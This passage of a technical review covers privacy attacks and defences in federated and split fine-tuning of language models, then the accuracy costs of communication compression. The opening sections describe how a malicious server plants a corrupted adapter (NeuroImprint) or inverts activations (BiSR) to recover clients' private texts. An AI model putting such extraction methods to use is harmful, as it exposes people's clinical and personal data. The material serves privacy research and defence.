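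Removing 99% of the gradient entries had no effect on the attack, because most of the entries outside the targeted matrices were already zero. Clipping the gradient at 1 stopped the attack, but Shrikanth and colleagues found that clipping had no effect on theirs. If clipping scales the whole gradient by one factor, an attacker might be able to estimate that factor and undo the scaling.

Anyone who checks the model can easily notice MineGrad, because the altered model no longer makes useful predictions. Sami and colleagues reply that phones train in the background, often at night, and that the server needs only one round. The attack could plausibly go unnoticed on phones, but a hospital would probably test the model first.

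### A backdoor that leaves the model working

Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026) removed this weakness in *From Efficiency to Leakage* with their NeuroImprint attack. The server leaves the pretrained model unchanged and corrupts only one adapter, attached to the embedding layer. Each of the adapter's neurons is designed to respond to just one of the client's texts and store it. Unlike MineGrad, which recovers one token per sum, NeuroImprint feeds a compressed version of the whole text into one neuron, so a single neuron can store hundreds of tokens.

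This also gets around Adam's mixing of earlier gradients into each update, because the client updates a neuron only once if it responds to only one text. The server divides the change in the neuron's weights by the change in its bias, as in the formula above, and converts the result back into words. The rescaling still loses some detail, because Adam's first change to a parameter depends almost entirely on the sign of its gradient.

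The adapter adds the same number to every entry of a token's vector. The next step, layer normalisation, subtracts the average of the entries, so the added number disappears and the rest of the model behaves as if the adapter weren't there. In tests with GPT-2, accuracy with the attack was within about one percentage point of accuracy without it.

Shi and colleagues simulated ten clients with 800 texts each, protected by secure aggregation. Each client trained for 16 steps in batches of 50, and the server used 2,000 slots. They report recovering 59 to 79% of one client's texts, though the rate was as low as 53% in one setting. These rates count whole texts, which need not match word for word. They also scored how close each recovered text was in meaning to the original, with 1 being identical. Average scores were 0.95 or more with plain gradient descent and between 0.52 and 0.93 with AdamW.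 In one AdamW example about Beyoncé, "a hiatus from her music career" became "several hiatus beside hers music career".

Most of the missing texts are missing because they fell into the same slot as another text by chance. If 800 texts fall at random into 2,000 equally likely slots, about 67% of them get a slot to themselves, which is close to the middle of the reported range. Adding slots raises this share but makes the adapter larger. For Llama 3.2, 2,000 slots take about 200 megabytes, which is less than 3% of the model's size but more than the whole adapter update in the hospital study.

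To set the slots' ranges, the server also needs public text that resembles the private text. When it used general Wikipedia questions to attack consumer health questions, it recovered only 24.5% of texts with plain gradient descent and 46.9% with AdamW. When it used clinical records to attack Wikipedia questions, it recovered 67.2% and 73.5%, respectively.

The NeuroImprint attack worked about equally well when clients used LoRA in all the transformer layers, but the corrupted adapter was always full-width. Shi and colleagues explain that LoRA isn't suitable for the storage layer because the low-rank approximation destroys too much of what the layer stores. A client that trains only LoRA matrices and refuses any other module is therefore not exposed to NeuroImprint as published.

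### What a client can check

The attacks differ in how much the server has to change, and therefore in what a client could notice.

| Attack | What the server alters | What could reveal it |
|---|---|---|
| Span test on LoRA | Nothing | Nothing |
| UTR | Nothing | Nothing |
| MineGrad | Frozen model and LoRA matrices | A mismatch with the public model; useless predictions |
| NeuroImprint | One adapter and its activation function | Near-identical rows of weights; unusual biases |

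Clients can block MineGrad by downloading the pretrained model from its original publisher instead of the server, or by checking the file fingerprints against the published ones. They can also compare the adapters they receive, which would expose a server that singles out one client. Neither check helps if the server sends everyone the same corrupted adapter, as it could if its operator wanted texts without knowing whose they were.

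*TriShield* (Wei, 2026) proposes a defence for that case that runs entirely on the client's computer. The client first scans the adapter for rows that are nearly constant or nearly identical and replaces them with random numbers. It then runs three practice steps on public text, which fill Adam's running averages with values the server doesn't know but leave the model unchanged. After training on the private text, it computes the main directions of gradients from public text and discards any part of its update outside them.

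Wei tested the full defence on GPT-2 with LoRA of rank 8. The attack recovered no private tokens from clients with 8 to 1,024 texts, and neither did any of five variants designed to evade parts of the defence. One variant got past the scan, and only the last stage stopped it. When Wei kept more of the gradient directions, that variant succeeded in four of its eight slots. On the larger Llama-Guard-3-1B, Wei tested only the scan, which found all 128 planted rows.

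The scan is sensible and takes little compute, and Shi and colleagues suggest looking for the same traces. The evidence for the rest of the defence is weak. Wei planted the test attack in LoRA rows, but NeuroImprint uses a full-width adapter because LoRA stores too little. Wei claims zero loss of utility in the title, but the last stage keeps only about 12% of the gradient, and the accuracy loss of under 0.3% on standard datasets is a projection. Wei measured accuracy on 15 training sentences, of which the model classified eight correctly without the defence and seven with it.

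Wei also claims to prove that the cleaned update contains no information about any single text. The proof assumes that everything the attacker stored lies at right angles to the directions the client keeps, so discarding the other directions removes it by definition. That assumption may not hold for real text. Fine-tuning on a clinic's notes helps only if the part of the update the client keeps depends on those notes, and the proof doesn't bound how much that part reveals.

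## Does splitting the model between parties hide the text?

In all the schemes so far, the client trains on its own computer and sends back some part of the model's gradient. Some clients can't do this, because the model is too large for their hardware or its owner won't release it. They can instead run a few layers themselves and leave the rest to another party. Nobody then sends a gradient for the whole model, but the parties have to exchange the model's intermediate results, which are also computed from the private text.

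### What split learning sends

In split learning, the client runs the first layers of the model and a server runs most of the others. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *A Survey on Split Learning for LLM Fine-Tuning*, describe two versions. In the two-part version, the client also sends the labels, and the server computes the loss. This is useless for hiding text from the server, because the labels in next-token training are the text itself, shifted by one token. In the three-part version, the client keeps the last layers and the labels. One training step then takes four messages:

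1. The client sends the activations from its first layers, one vector per token.
2. The server runs the middle layers and returns their activations.
3. The client runs the last layers, computes the loss, and sends the gradient for the activations it has just received.
4. The server works backward through the middle layers and returns the gradient for the activations in message 1.

These gradients measure how the loss changes with each number in the activations, not with each parameter. When several clients train together, each also sends the server the updates to its own layers, and those updates are still vulnerable to the attacks already described.

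Split learning doesn't reduce the amount of data sent. With a hidden dimension of 4,096 and 16 bits per number, each message for an 800-token note is 6.6 megabytes. One pass over 600 such notes requires sending nearly 16 gigabytes, while the adapter update in the hospital study was 168 megabytes.

Split learning also removes the mixing that makes large updates hard to attack. An ordinary gradient adds up contributions from many tokens, so the span test fails when there are too many. In split learning, every token has its own vector in each message, so a client with 600 notes is as exposed as a client with one. Secure aggregation can't hide these vectors, because the server needs each one to run its layers.

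*Unveiling the Vulnerability of Private Fine-Tuning in Split-Based Frameworks* (Chen, Qin and colleagues, 2024) presents BiSR, an attack exploiting two properties that make language models especially vulnerable. Fine-tuning changes the pretrained weights so little that a server can use the public version in place of the client's private layers. The input and the labels are also nearly the same text, so the server can use the activations and the gradients together.

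### How much the activations reveal

In *What Gradients Add to Text Leakage in Split Language Models* (October 2026), Politis and Pappas measured what each signal adds to text leakage. They split GPT-2 after its sixth layer, trained it on short Wikipedia passages, and attacked 256 other passages of 32 tokens each. Their attacker sees the traffic between client and server. It has the public weights of the first six layers and 32 public passages, but not the labels or the server's layers.

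The attacker uses the public passages to fit a linear map from activations back to word vectors, and lists the 32 most likely tokens for each position. It then builds the text from left to right, running each position's candidates through its copy of the client's layers and keeping the two partial texts whose activations best match the real ones. The gradient at each position depends on the next token, so an attacker that also sees the gradients from message 4 replaces half of the candidates with tokens inferred from those gradients.

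| What the attacker sees | Tokens recovered | Passages recovered exactly |
|---|---|---|
| Activations only | 94.20% | 13.71% |
| Activations and gradients | 97.38% | 37.77% |

The two measures differ so much because a single wrong token makes the whole passage count as wrong. If errors fell independently, a passage of 32 tokens would be entirely right with probability 0.942<sup>32</sup>, or 15%, without the gradients, and 0.9738<sup>32</sup>, or 43%, with them. These figures are close to the measured ones. Using the gradients corrects about 55% of the remaining wrong tokens, which raises the token score only slightly but removes the last error from many passages.

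The exact-match score also makes the attack look weaker than it is. Both attackers got the first token wrong in nearly half of their attempts, and gradients don't help with that token because no earlier position predicts it. In about a third of these cases, the only mistake was a space before the word, which a reader would not have noticed.

Activations also cross the split when the client uses the finished model, so the 94% applies to ordinary use as well as to training. Adding random noise to the gradients helped little. The attacker still recovered 96.83% of tokens when the noise was as large as a typical gradient entry.

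Politis and Pappas also tested secret mixup, a defence in which the client sends a blend of 75% of the true activation and 25% of a decoy from earlier training text. The attacker still recovered 83 to 91% of tokens, though at most 1.48% of passages exactly. It found 48 to 66% of names and at least 94% of numbers, which in a clinical note include doses and dates. The defence also raised the model's perplexity (*e* raised to the power of the loss) by 27 to 32%. These attacks did not account for the mixing, so one that did could recover more.

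### Why noise fails, and a learned disguise

Larger models leak as much. In *Privacy-Preserving Split Learning for Federated LLM Fine-Tuning*, Jin, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested attacks on four models of 3 to 14 billion parameters, with text from banking requests, service enquiries and counselling dialogues. Without a defence, the BiSR attack scored 95 to 100% on ROUGE-1.

They explain that noise works badly here because the server has a copy of the last layers after the clients' updates have been averaged. It can therefore finish the calculation itself and read off the model's predictions for the next token. Fine-tuning is meant to make those predictions correct, so noise strong enough to ruin them for the server also ruins the training. Two kinds of noise left BiSR's score above 80% in every test. A third defence, which penalises similarity between the activations and the input, brought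 the score below 80% only when the fine-tuned model had become useless.

Their own defence, PrivPair, puts two small networks on the client. One alters the activations before the client sends them, so that the server's predictions make no sense. The other converts the server's output into a form the client's last layers can use. The client trains both networks on public conversations before private training begins, adjusts them occasionally afterwards, and never sends them to the server. With PrivPair, BiSR's ROUGE-1 fell to 27% or less. For a single client, accuracy on the two classification tasks dropped by at most 4.5 points.

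BiSR includes a network that converts activations back into text, and Jin and colleagues trained it only on unaltered activations. They argue that a server can't do better because it never sees the client's altering network. However, the server could follow the published method to make its own altering networks and train BiSR on their output. The paper doesn't test this, so the low scores show only that PrivPair defeats an attack that wasn't trained to counter it. The paper's theorem is about whether training converges and doesn't guarantee privacy.

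### Hiding the labels

The gradient in message 3 reveals the labels. The clearest case is a client that keeps only the output table, whose rows *W<sub>j</sub>* score the candidates for the next token. If *h<sub>i</sub>* is the vector at position *i*, *p<sub>j</sub>* is the probability the model gives to token *j*, and *N* is the number of predicted tokens, then

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial h_i} = \frac{1}{N}\Big(\sum_j p_j W_j - W_{\text{next}}\Big)$$

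A server with a copy of the table can compute the sum, because it produced *h<sub>i</sub>*. It then subtracts and reads off the row of the token that came next. If the client keeps several layers, the server has to search for the labels whose gradient matches, using the pretrained layers in place of the client's. In August 2026 Miao, Mao and colleagues proposed a defence against this search in *Gradient Mirage*.

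The client runs the backward calculation twice, once on every token to train its own last layers and once on only some of the tokens to compute the gradient for the server. It multiplies each token's contribution to the server's gradient by a random factor between 1,500 and 2,000, then turns the gradient in a random direction without changing its length. When the gradient comes back in message 4, the client divides it by the average factor, 1,750.

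The table shows results for one dataset of programming instructions, with the defence at the stronger of its two main settings. ROUGE-L scores are percentages, and lower perplexity is better.

| Model | ROUGE-L, no defence | ROUGE-L, defended | Perplexity, no defence | Perplexity, defended | Perplexity, training the last layers only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 100 | 20 | 4.44 | 4.45 | 4.83 |
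| Llama-2-7B | 99 | 10 | 4.73 | 4.82 | 4.96 |
| DeepSeek-LLM-7B | 100 | 7 | 4.38 | 5.30 | 5.44 |

The defence barely reduced performance on Llama-3. On DeepSeek, it removed most of the benefit of training with the server, since a client that trained only its own last layers and sent no gradient did nearly as well as one that used the defence.

Miao and colleagues tried one attack that accounts for the random factors and estimates an overall scale, and it did no better than the ordinary attack. They didn't try one that guesses which tokens the client left out. Their formal guarantee concerns the random turn. For two gradient directions separated by an angle *θ*, any output is at most *e*<sup>*εθ*</sup> times as likely under one as under the other, and *ε* is 512 in the table. For directions at right angles the bound is *e*<sup>804</sup>, which does not rule out an observer telling them apart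 with near certainty.

Gradient Mirage also leaves the activations in message 1 unprotected. Politis and Pappas recovered 94% of tokens from the activations alone, and recovering the tokens also reveals the labels, because they are the same text. The defence could therefore be useful only when combined with something that protects the activations.

### Sharing the experts of a mixture-of-experts model

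Many recent language models are mixtures of experts. Each layer has several feed-forward networks, called experts, instead of one, and a small router picks a few of them for each token. *PC-MoE* (Zhang, Ding and Low, 2025) divides the experts among the organisations that train together. The experts contain 93% of the model's trainable parameters, so each party needed about a third of the usual peak memory.

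Each party keeps its text, its labels, its routers and its own copy of everything except the experts. It also hosts an equal share of the experts for all parties. When a router picks an expert that another party hosts, the token's activation is sent to that party. According to the paper's main description, the host then runs its own copy of the following layers until a router picks an expert elsewhere, and the final activation returns to the owner of the text, which computes the loss. In the paper's pseudocode, the activation returns to the owner after every expert. In the backward pass, the host receives the gradient for its expert's output, updates the expert, and passes on the gradient for the expert's input. No party sends parameters or parameter gradients, and the parties never average their models.

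Eight parties tested this on seven question-answering and reasoning benchmarks. The table gives accuracy in per cent and, in brackets, the number of rounds until accuracy stopped improving.

| Benchmark | Training alone | PC-MoE | Pooled data |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-C | 60.7 (8) | 61.0 (3) | 61.5 (2) |
| OpenBookQA | 62.1 (11) | 63.3 (9) | 63.8 (9) |
| SuperGLUE | 39.1 (10) | 46.3 (9) | 47.5 (5) |
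| MMLU-Redux | 42.3 (8) | 42.0 (3) | 42.3 (8) |
| AGIEval | 24.1 (10) | 26.3 (7) | 26.3 (5) |
| BBH | 11.9 (7) | 13.2 (6) | 14.8 (6) |
| MedQA | 26.8 (9) | 28.4 (9) | 29.0 (8) |

PC-MoE came within about two points of pooled training on every benchmark and usually needed fewer rounds than training alone. This is a weak test, though, because pooling the data improved on training alone by only 2.6 points on average, and more than half of PC-MoE's total gain came from SuperGLUE.

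Zhang and colleagues claim that splitting the model between parties "breaks that trade-off" between privacy and accuracy. They tested privacy with one published attack, which tries to reconstruct text from partial gradients. They gave it the gradients of every expert layer, more than any single party would see. On ten questions from each of three benchmarks, the attack scored between 2% and 8% on ROUGE-1 and zero on ROUGE-2.

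This attack doesn't use the most revealing data a host receives, which is the activations that serve as input vectors to its experts. The protocol sends these vectors directly to the host, as split learning sends them to the server, so the host doesn't need to reconstruct them from its experts' gradients. Nobody adapted an attack to the activations.

The paper argues that each host sees only a tiny part of the vectors. In its example, routers choose two experts per token at random and eight parties share the experts, so a host sees a given token at any one layer with probability 1 − (7/8)<sup>2</sup>, or 23%. But the model has 16 expert layers, so the host would see that token in at least one of them with probability 1 − (7/8)<sup>32</sup>, or 99%. The host would get vectors from scattered layers, with gaps, and from a model whose other parts have drifted from its own copy. This would make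 the left-to-right search harder, but how much harder is unknown.

The choice of experts can reveal text even without activations. In *Expert Selections In MoE Models Reveal (Almost) As Much As Text*, Nuriyev and Kulp (2026) trained a decoder on 100 million tokens of public text to recover tokens from the list of experts that gpt-oss-20b, an open-weight model from OpenAI, used to process them. The decoder recovered 91.2% of the tokens in 32-token passages. It had the choices at all 24 layers, while a PC-MoE host knows only about calls to its own experts. Nuriyev and Kulp didn't measure how well the decoder works with only some of the choices.

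Zhang and colleagues also describe their privacy guarantee as provable. The bound on the chance of reconstruction in one training step is

$$\mathcal{R} \le \frac{k}{n}\cdot\frac{K\gamma}{(1-\gamma)^2}\cdot \min(kq,\ q_{\text{all}})$$

Here *n* is the number of parties, *k* the number of experts per token, and *q* the chance that one expert's gradient is enough to reconstruct the text; *q*<sub>all</sub> is the same chance for all the experts together. The paper assumes that each additional member makes a group of colluding parties less likely by a factor *γ*, and *K* scales those probabilities so that they add up to one. With two experts, eight parties and *γ* = 0.5, the bound is about a quarter of the last term. The proof does not show that *q* is small. If one expert's gradient always gave the text away, the bound would allow a leak in one step out of four, and training takes many steps.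 The result depends on assumptions about attackers, so it is much weaker than a guarantee that holds whatever the attacker does.

### Sharing a finished expert

*FlexOlmo* (Shi, Bhagia and colleagues, 2025), from the Allen Institute for AI, lets data owners contribute to a shared model without exchanging anything during training. They start from a public model with seven billion parameters. Each owner copies the model's feed-forward networks and trains the copy as a new expert beside the frozen original. Because every expert learns to work with the same public model, the experts also work together when combined later. The owner sends the finished expert, which has about four billion parameters, and a vector the router uses to choose which tokens to send to it. Owners can work at different times, and anyone can remove an expert later without retraining the rest.

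The team simulated private data with public datasets. In the smaller experiment, the owners held mathematics, educational text and code. The average scores cover 24 tasks.

| Model | Average score |
|---|---|
| Public model only | 36.9 |
| FlexOlmo | 47.8 |
| Pooled data, same computing, half the data | 46.3 |
| Pooled data, twice the computing, all the data | 51.5 |

Shi and colleagues report an average gain of 41%, but the averages in the table give 30%. FlexOlmo still beat pooled training that used the same amount of computing, but fell 3.7 points short of pooled training on all the data. With seven private datasets and more tasks, the average rose from 42.4 to 52.4. This larger combined model scored 17.2 on programming, below the 21.0 of a model trained only on code.

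The method needs a lot of text, so it would suit a publisher better than a clinic. Each owner trained on 50 billion tokens, about 100,000 times as many as a hospital would have in 600 notes of 800 tokens each.

Sending a finished expert is like federated averaging with a single, very long round. Anyone can subtract the public starting point and get the owner's whole update. No published attack can recover individual texts from a sum over 50 billion tokens, but the weights may have memorised some of them. Shi and colleagues tested this with 10,000 documents from the mathematics data. They generated ten continuations from the first 32 tokens of each document and counted it as extracted if any continuation was at least 90% similar to the original. The extraction rate was 0.1% for a public model not trained on the data, because some openings have only one plausible continuation. It was 1.6% for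 an ordinary model trained on the mathematics data and 0.7% for FlexOlmo with its mathematics expert.

These rates are low, but 0.7% of 10,000 documents is still 70. The test covers only one attack, in which the attacker already has the opening of the text. For private or sensitive data, Shi and colleagues recommend training the expert with differential privacy, which limits how much any one contribution can change the result.

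The router vector can also leak information about the owner's documents. It starts as the average of the embeddings (numerical summaries) of a sample of those documents. *MetaMoE* (2026) points out that sharing this average exposes small owners most, since each document makes up a larger share of it. With a single document, the average would be that document's embedding. FlexOlmo then adjusts the vector during training, so the owner doesn't send the exact average, but nobody has shown that the adjustment hides the average. An optional last step reveals a little more, because owners pick public documents that resemble their private ones. Skipping it lowered the average score by about one point.

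### Sharing predictions or synthetic text

Owners could also keep their trained models and share only predictions. Shi and colleagues tested a method that would allow this, which takes a weighted average of the models' probabilities for the next token. It scored 43.4 in the smaller experiment against FlexOlmo's 47.8, though it was better at programming, with 22.3 against 17.3. Every answer would require all the owners' computers, or at least the chosen ones, to be running. An owner could instead use its model to write synthetic text and share that for training. Neither option is private by default, because both expose the output of a model trained on private text. The extraction test obtained its copies from such output, and the model trained on the mathematics data reproduced 1.6% of the documents.

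## What does sending less cost in accuracy and convergence?

Engineers developed most of the methods for sending less to save bandwidth, not to protect privacy. A client can send fewer entries of each update, exchange updates less often, or train fewer parameters. Any of these can make the model less accurate or slower to train. The size of these effects depends mainly on what the client does with the part it leaves out, how long training lasts, and how much the clients' data differ.

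### Sending the rest later

If clients only ever send their largest gradient entries, a parameter whose entry is always small never changes. Compressed training can even diverge from the best model. *Error Feedback for Muon and Friends* (2025) cites a case in which it does so exponentially, although the loss is only the average of three bowl-shaped functions.

Error feedback prevents this. The client stores whatever it leaves out, adds it to the next gradient, and then picks the largest entries of the sum. The table shows two rounds with four parameters and *k* = 1.

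| Round | New gradient | New gradient plus stored part | Sent | Stored for later |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (5, −3, 1, 0.5) | (5, −3, 1, 0.5) | 5 | (0, −3, 1, 0.5) |
| 2 | (1, −2.5, 0.5, 0.5) | (1, −5.5, 1.5, 1) | −5.5 | (1, 0, 1.5, 1) |

Without error feedback, the client would have sent −2.5 in the second round, and the server would never have received the −3 left over from the first. With it, the server has received (5, −5.5, 0, 0) and the client still stores (1, 0, 1.5, 1). These add up to the sum of the two gradients, so the server is missing only what the client still stores.

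A client that sends 1% of each update therefore still sends much of the other 99% later. The delayed entries arrive mixed with newer ones, which may help to hide a text if the client has moved on to other notes. If it trains on the same notes in every round, the mixture contains only those notes. For example, if the first gradient had come up again unchanged in round 2, the client would have sent −6, which is twice −3, and the server could have worked out the two largest entries of that gradient instead of one.

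Error feedback also requires clients to take part in more than one round. A hospital can store the unsent part of its update and send it in a later round, but a phone that takes part only once never sends the rest of its update.

### What the theory guarantees

Stich, Cordonnier and Jaggi (2018), in *Sparsified SGD with Memory*, published one of the first proofs that training with error feedback converges. Their proof works for any compressor *C* that, on average, discards no more than a fixed share of a vector's squared length:

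$$\mathbb{E}\,\lVert x - C(x)\rVert^2 \le \left(1-\frac{k}{d}\right)\lVert x\rVert^2$$

Here *d* is the number of parameters. Top-*k* always meets this condition, usually with room to spare. In round 1 of the example, it discarded 29% of the squared length, and the limit was 75%. After *T* steps, the expected gap between the loss of the trained model (a weighted average of the models along the way) and the lowest possible loss *f*\* is

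$$\mathbb{E} f(\bar{x}_T) - f^* = O\!\left(\frac{G^2}{\mu T}\right) + O\!\left(\frac{d^2}{k^2}\cdot\frac{G^2\kappa}{\mu T^2}\right) + O\!\left(\frac{d^3}{k^3}\cdot\frac{G^2}{\mu T^3}\right)$$

*G*<sup>2</sup> is a bound on the average squared size of the gradients, *μ* measures how strongly the loss curves upward, and *κ* is the ratio between its steepest and shallowest curvature. The first term is the rate of ordinary training and doesn't contain *k*, so sending less only affects the other two terms, which shrink faster as training goes on. A client that keeps 1% of the entries has *d/k* = 100, which multiplies the last two terms by 10,000 and a million. They become negligible once *T* is well above (*d/k*)√*κ*, which is 10,000 steps if *κ* = 10,000.

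Sending less therefore barely slows convergence in a long run but can slow it considerably in a short one. Error feedback makes a large difference. Without it, a client that sends a random 1% of the entries, scales them up by 100 to compensate, and discards the rest could need up to 100 times as many steps under the same theory.

The proof assumes a single worker, bounded gradients, and a smooth, strongly convex loss, which has a single lowest point. A language model's loss is not convex. *Qsparse-local-SGD* (2019) covers several workers that take local steps and send sparse, rounded updates, but still assumes bounded gradients. *Improved Convergence in Parameter-Agnostic Error Feedback through Momentum* (2025) assumes less about the loss, mainly that it is smooth and has a lower bound, and also assumes limited gradient noise. Without convexity, such proofs typically show only that the gradient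 shrinks towards zero, which can happen far from the best model.

When several workers each send only their largest gradient entries, those entries can cancel out, which can't happen with a single worker. *An All-Reduce Compatible Top-K Compressor for Communication-Efficient Distributed Learning* (2025) gives an example in which one client's gradient is (−1, 0.1) and the other's is (1, 0.1). Their average is (0, 0.1), so both would benefit from the same small change to the second parameter. With *k* = 1, they send −1 and 1 instead, and the model doesn't move. With error feedback, the unsent second entry grows by 0.1 every round. If the gradients stay the same, it exceeds the first entry in round 11, and both clients send it. The more the clients disagree about the large entries, the longer it takes them to send the smaller ones they agree on.

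### Exchanging updates less often

The main drawback of federated averaging is client drift, where clients with different data update their copies of the model in different directions during their local steps.

Suppose the model has a single parameter *w*. Hospital A's loss is ½*w*<sup>2</sup>, and hospital B's is 2(*w* − 10)<sup>2</sup>. The average of the two losses is lowest at *w* = 8, and one-step gradient sharing reaches that value. If each hospital instead trains until it minimizes its own loss, A returns 0 and B returns 10. The server averages them to 5, where the average loss is 31.25, compared with 20 at *w* = 8. Further rounds don't help, because the hospitals return the same two values every time. With fewer local steps, training settles somewhere between 5 and 8. If both losses were lowest at the same *w*, there would be no drift.

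DiLoCo (distributed low-communication training) adapts federated averaging to training language models from scratch. Douillard, Feng and colleagues (2023), in *DiLoCo*, had each worker, which is a group of processors rather than a hospital, take several hundred steps with the optimiser AdamW. The server then treats the average change as if it were a gradient. If *θ* is the shared model and *θ<sub>r</sub>* is the model that worker *r* of *R* returns,

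$$\bar\Delta = \frac{1}{R}\sum_{r}(\theta-\theta_r), \qquad m \leftarrow \beta m + \bar\Delta, \qquad \theta \leftarrow \theta - \alpha(\bar\Delta + \beta m)$$

The vector *m* is the momentum, a decaying sum of earlier changes that keeps the model moving in directions common to successive rounds. Setting *α* = 1 and *β* = 0 gives plain federated averaging.

Douillard and colleagues trained a 150-million-parameter model on eight workers that exchanged updates every 500 steps, and it reached a perplexity of 15.02. Centralized training with the same amount of data and compute reached 15.30 while communicating at every step. A centralized run with smaller batches and eight times as many steps did better, at 14.72, but took eight times as long.

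This approach compares better with central training as models grow. In *Communication-Efficient Language Model Training Scales Reliably and Robustly*, Charles, Teston and colleagues (2025) tuned DiLoCo and central training separately at each size up to 2.4 billion parameters, then predicted good settings for larger models. Workers exchanged updates every 30 steps. The table shows the percentage difference in loss from central training.

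| Parameters | 2 workers | 4 workers | 8 workers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 35 million | +0.7 | +2.0 | +3.9 |
| 550 million | +0.2 | +0.7 | +1.7 |
| 2.4 billion | −0.1 | +0.3 | +1.1 |
| 10 billion | −0.2 | +0.3 | not reported |

These small differences in loss correspond to much larger differences in model size, because loss falls slowly as models grow. In the formula that Charles and colleagues fitted to central training, loss is proportional to the number of parameters raised to the power −0.095. A loss 1.1% higher is what central training would give with a model about a tenth smaller, and a loss 3.9% higher corresponds to a model about a third smaller.

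The comparison also slightly favors DiLoCo. When Charles and colleagues ran it with a single worker, which saves no communication, it beat ordinary central training at every model size because of the extra momentum step. With eight workers at 2.4 billion parameters, the loss was 1.5% higher than this stronger baseline, compared with 1.1% higher than ordinary central training.

*Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (Google's Decoupled DiLoCo team, 2026) removes the requirement that all workers wait for each other, so that training can continue when hardware fails. A model with five billion parameters, trained this way on a trillion tokens with eight workers, averaged 69.8 on seven text benchmarks. The centrally trained model averaged 70.1, and the gap is about the size of the differences between repeated runs. Central training needed about 100 times as much bandwidth.

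### Sparse updates over the internet

SparseLoCo combines local steps with top-*k*, error feedback and rounding to two bits. Sarfi, Thérien and colleagues (2025), in *Overcoming the Communication-Performance Tradeoff in LLM Pretraining*, first tried adding top-*k* to DiLoCo. This worked badly, they think because the momentum keeps repeating the few large entries that get through. They then removed the momentum and kept the error feedback. They multiply the stored remainder by 0.95 each round, which makes it a fading sum of earlier changes, and it had much the same effect as the momentum.

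Eight workers trained a model with 512 million parameters on ten billion tokens of web text. Each total below is the size of an update multiplied by the number of exchanges.

| Method | Entries sent | Size of one update | Exchanges | Total per worker | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Central training | 100% | 1,020 MB | 2,445 | 2,494 GB | 2.69 |
| DiLoCo | 100% | 512 MB | 163 | 84 GB | 2.76 |
| SparseLoCo | 3.12% | 17.2 MB | 163 | 2.8 GB | 2.70 |
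| SparseLoCo | 0.78% | 5.5 MB | 163 | 0.9 GB | 2.79 |

Sending 3.12% of the entries cut total traffic by a factor of almost 900 and raised the loss by only 0.01. The loss was still lower than when DiLoCo sent the complete update. Sending less therefore does not always reduce accuracy, although the reduction in traffic comes with a different way of updating the model.

Sending entries from random positions avoids the leak from top-*k* positions, but it reduces accuracy. When workers sent a random 3.12% of entries instead of the largest 3.12%, the loss rose from 2.70 to 2.98, which is about 32% higher in perplexity. Rounding the values to two bits did not hurt training, but rounding them to one bit ruined it, with a loss of 4.79.

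Loss also rises with the number of workers. With 50 local steps between exchanges, the best SparseLoCo setting had a loss of 2.78 with eight workers, 2.80 with 16 and 2.88 with 32, compared with 2.69 for central training. In the largest controlled test, with two billion parameters and 16 workers, the loss was 2.36, compared with 2.34 for central training.

Half of the SparseLoCo team works for or with Covenant AI, which used the method in a much larger training run. In *Covenant-72B*, Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues (2026) trained a 72-billion-parameter model on about 1.1 trillion tokens over ordinary internet connections. Anybody with at least eight high-end Nvidia processors could join, and at least 70 participants did, with an average of 17 contributing to each round. In each round, they trained for 30 steps, or about 20 minutes, and then spent 70 seconds exchanging updates.

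The team reports compressing updates more than 146-fold by splitting each one into blocks of 4,096 entries and sending only the 64 largest from each block. Each entry sent takes two bits for its value and 12 for its position, so a block shrinks from 131,072 bits to 896. Since participants exchanged updates only once every 30 steps, they sent about 4,400 times less data than if they had exchanged full 32-bit gradients at every step.

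Lidin and colleagues compared the result with two centrally trained models of similar size. K2, with 65 billion parameters, was trained on 1.4 trillion tokens, and Meta's LLaMA-2-70B on two trillion.

| Benchmark (accuracy in per cent) | Covenant-72B | K2 | LLaMA-2-70B |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-Challenge | 56.8 | 53.8 | 57.4 |
| ARC-Easy | 80.9 | 76.0 | 79.6 |
| PIQA | 81.6 | 82.5 | 82.6 |
| OpenBookQA | 44.0 | 48.0 | 49.4 |
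| HellaSwag | 80.6 | 82.9 | 84.3 |
| WinoGrande | 75.9 | 76.4 | 80.4 |
| MMLU | 67.1 | 65.5 | 65.6 |
| Average | 69.6 | 69.3 | 71.3 |

The run shows that very sparse updates can train a large and useful model. Lidin and colleagues acknowledge that the three models differ in training text, tokeniser and amount of data, so comparing them doesn't reveal how much accuracy was lost to compression. LLaMA-2 also dates from 2023, so matching it is a modest achievement for a model from 2026. The controlled tests are better evidence of the loss, but they used much smaller models, of up to two billion parameters.

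### Fine-tuning with smaller adapters

A LoRA adapter can't represent every change that full fine-tuning could make, because its correction *BA* has only rank *r*. Federated averaging also introduces an error, because the server averages *A* and *B* separately. If one client has *B* = 1 and *A* = 3 and another has *B* = 3 and *A* = 1, both have a correction of 3, but the server's averages, *B* = 2 and *A* = 2, give a correction of 4.

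Two methods, FedEx-LoRA and FLoRA, avoid this error, but the data they exchange grow with the number of clients. Another, FFA-LoRA, freezes *A* and trains only *B*, which makes averaging exact and halves the traffic but limits what the adapter can learn. Singhal, Ponkshe and colleagues (2025), in *Fed-SB*, freeze both matrices and put a small trainable matrix *R* of size *r* × *r* between them. Averaging is then exact without any additional data:

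$$\frac{1}{c}\sum_{i=1}^{c} B R_i A = B\left(\frac{1}{c}\sum_{i=1}^{c} R_i\right)A$$

Here *c* is the number of clients. Since the size of *R* doesn't depend on the size of the layer, Fed-SB can use a much higher rank. At rank 200, each layer's *R* has 40,000 entries. The frozen matrices on either side of *R* limit what the clients can learn, so Fed-SB uses a starting point designed to imitate full fine-tuning as closely as the rank allows.

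Singhal and colleagues tested the method without any privacy noise. Five clients fine-tuned Llama-3.2 3B on commonsense questions, and 25 clients fine-tuned Gemma-2 9B on mathematics problems. The table shows how many numbers were exchanged per round, in millions, and the accuracy in per cent. Accuracy is the average over eight benchmarks for Llama and the score on GSM8K, a school mathematics test, for Gemma.

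| Method | Rank | Llama: numbers sent | Llama: accuracy | Gemma: numbers sent | Gemma: accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain federated LoRA | 32 | 48.6 | 74.0 | 108.0 | 74.2 |
| FFA-LoRA | 32 | 24.3 | 70.4 | 54.0 | 75.1 |
| FedEx-LoRA and FLoRA | 32 | 243.2 | 76.5 | 2,701.1 | 74.7 |
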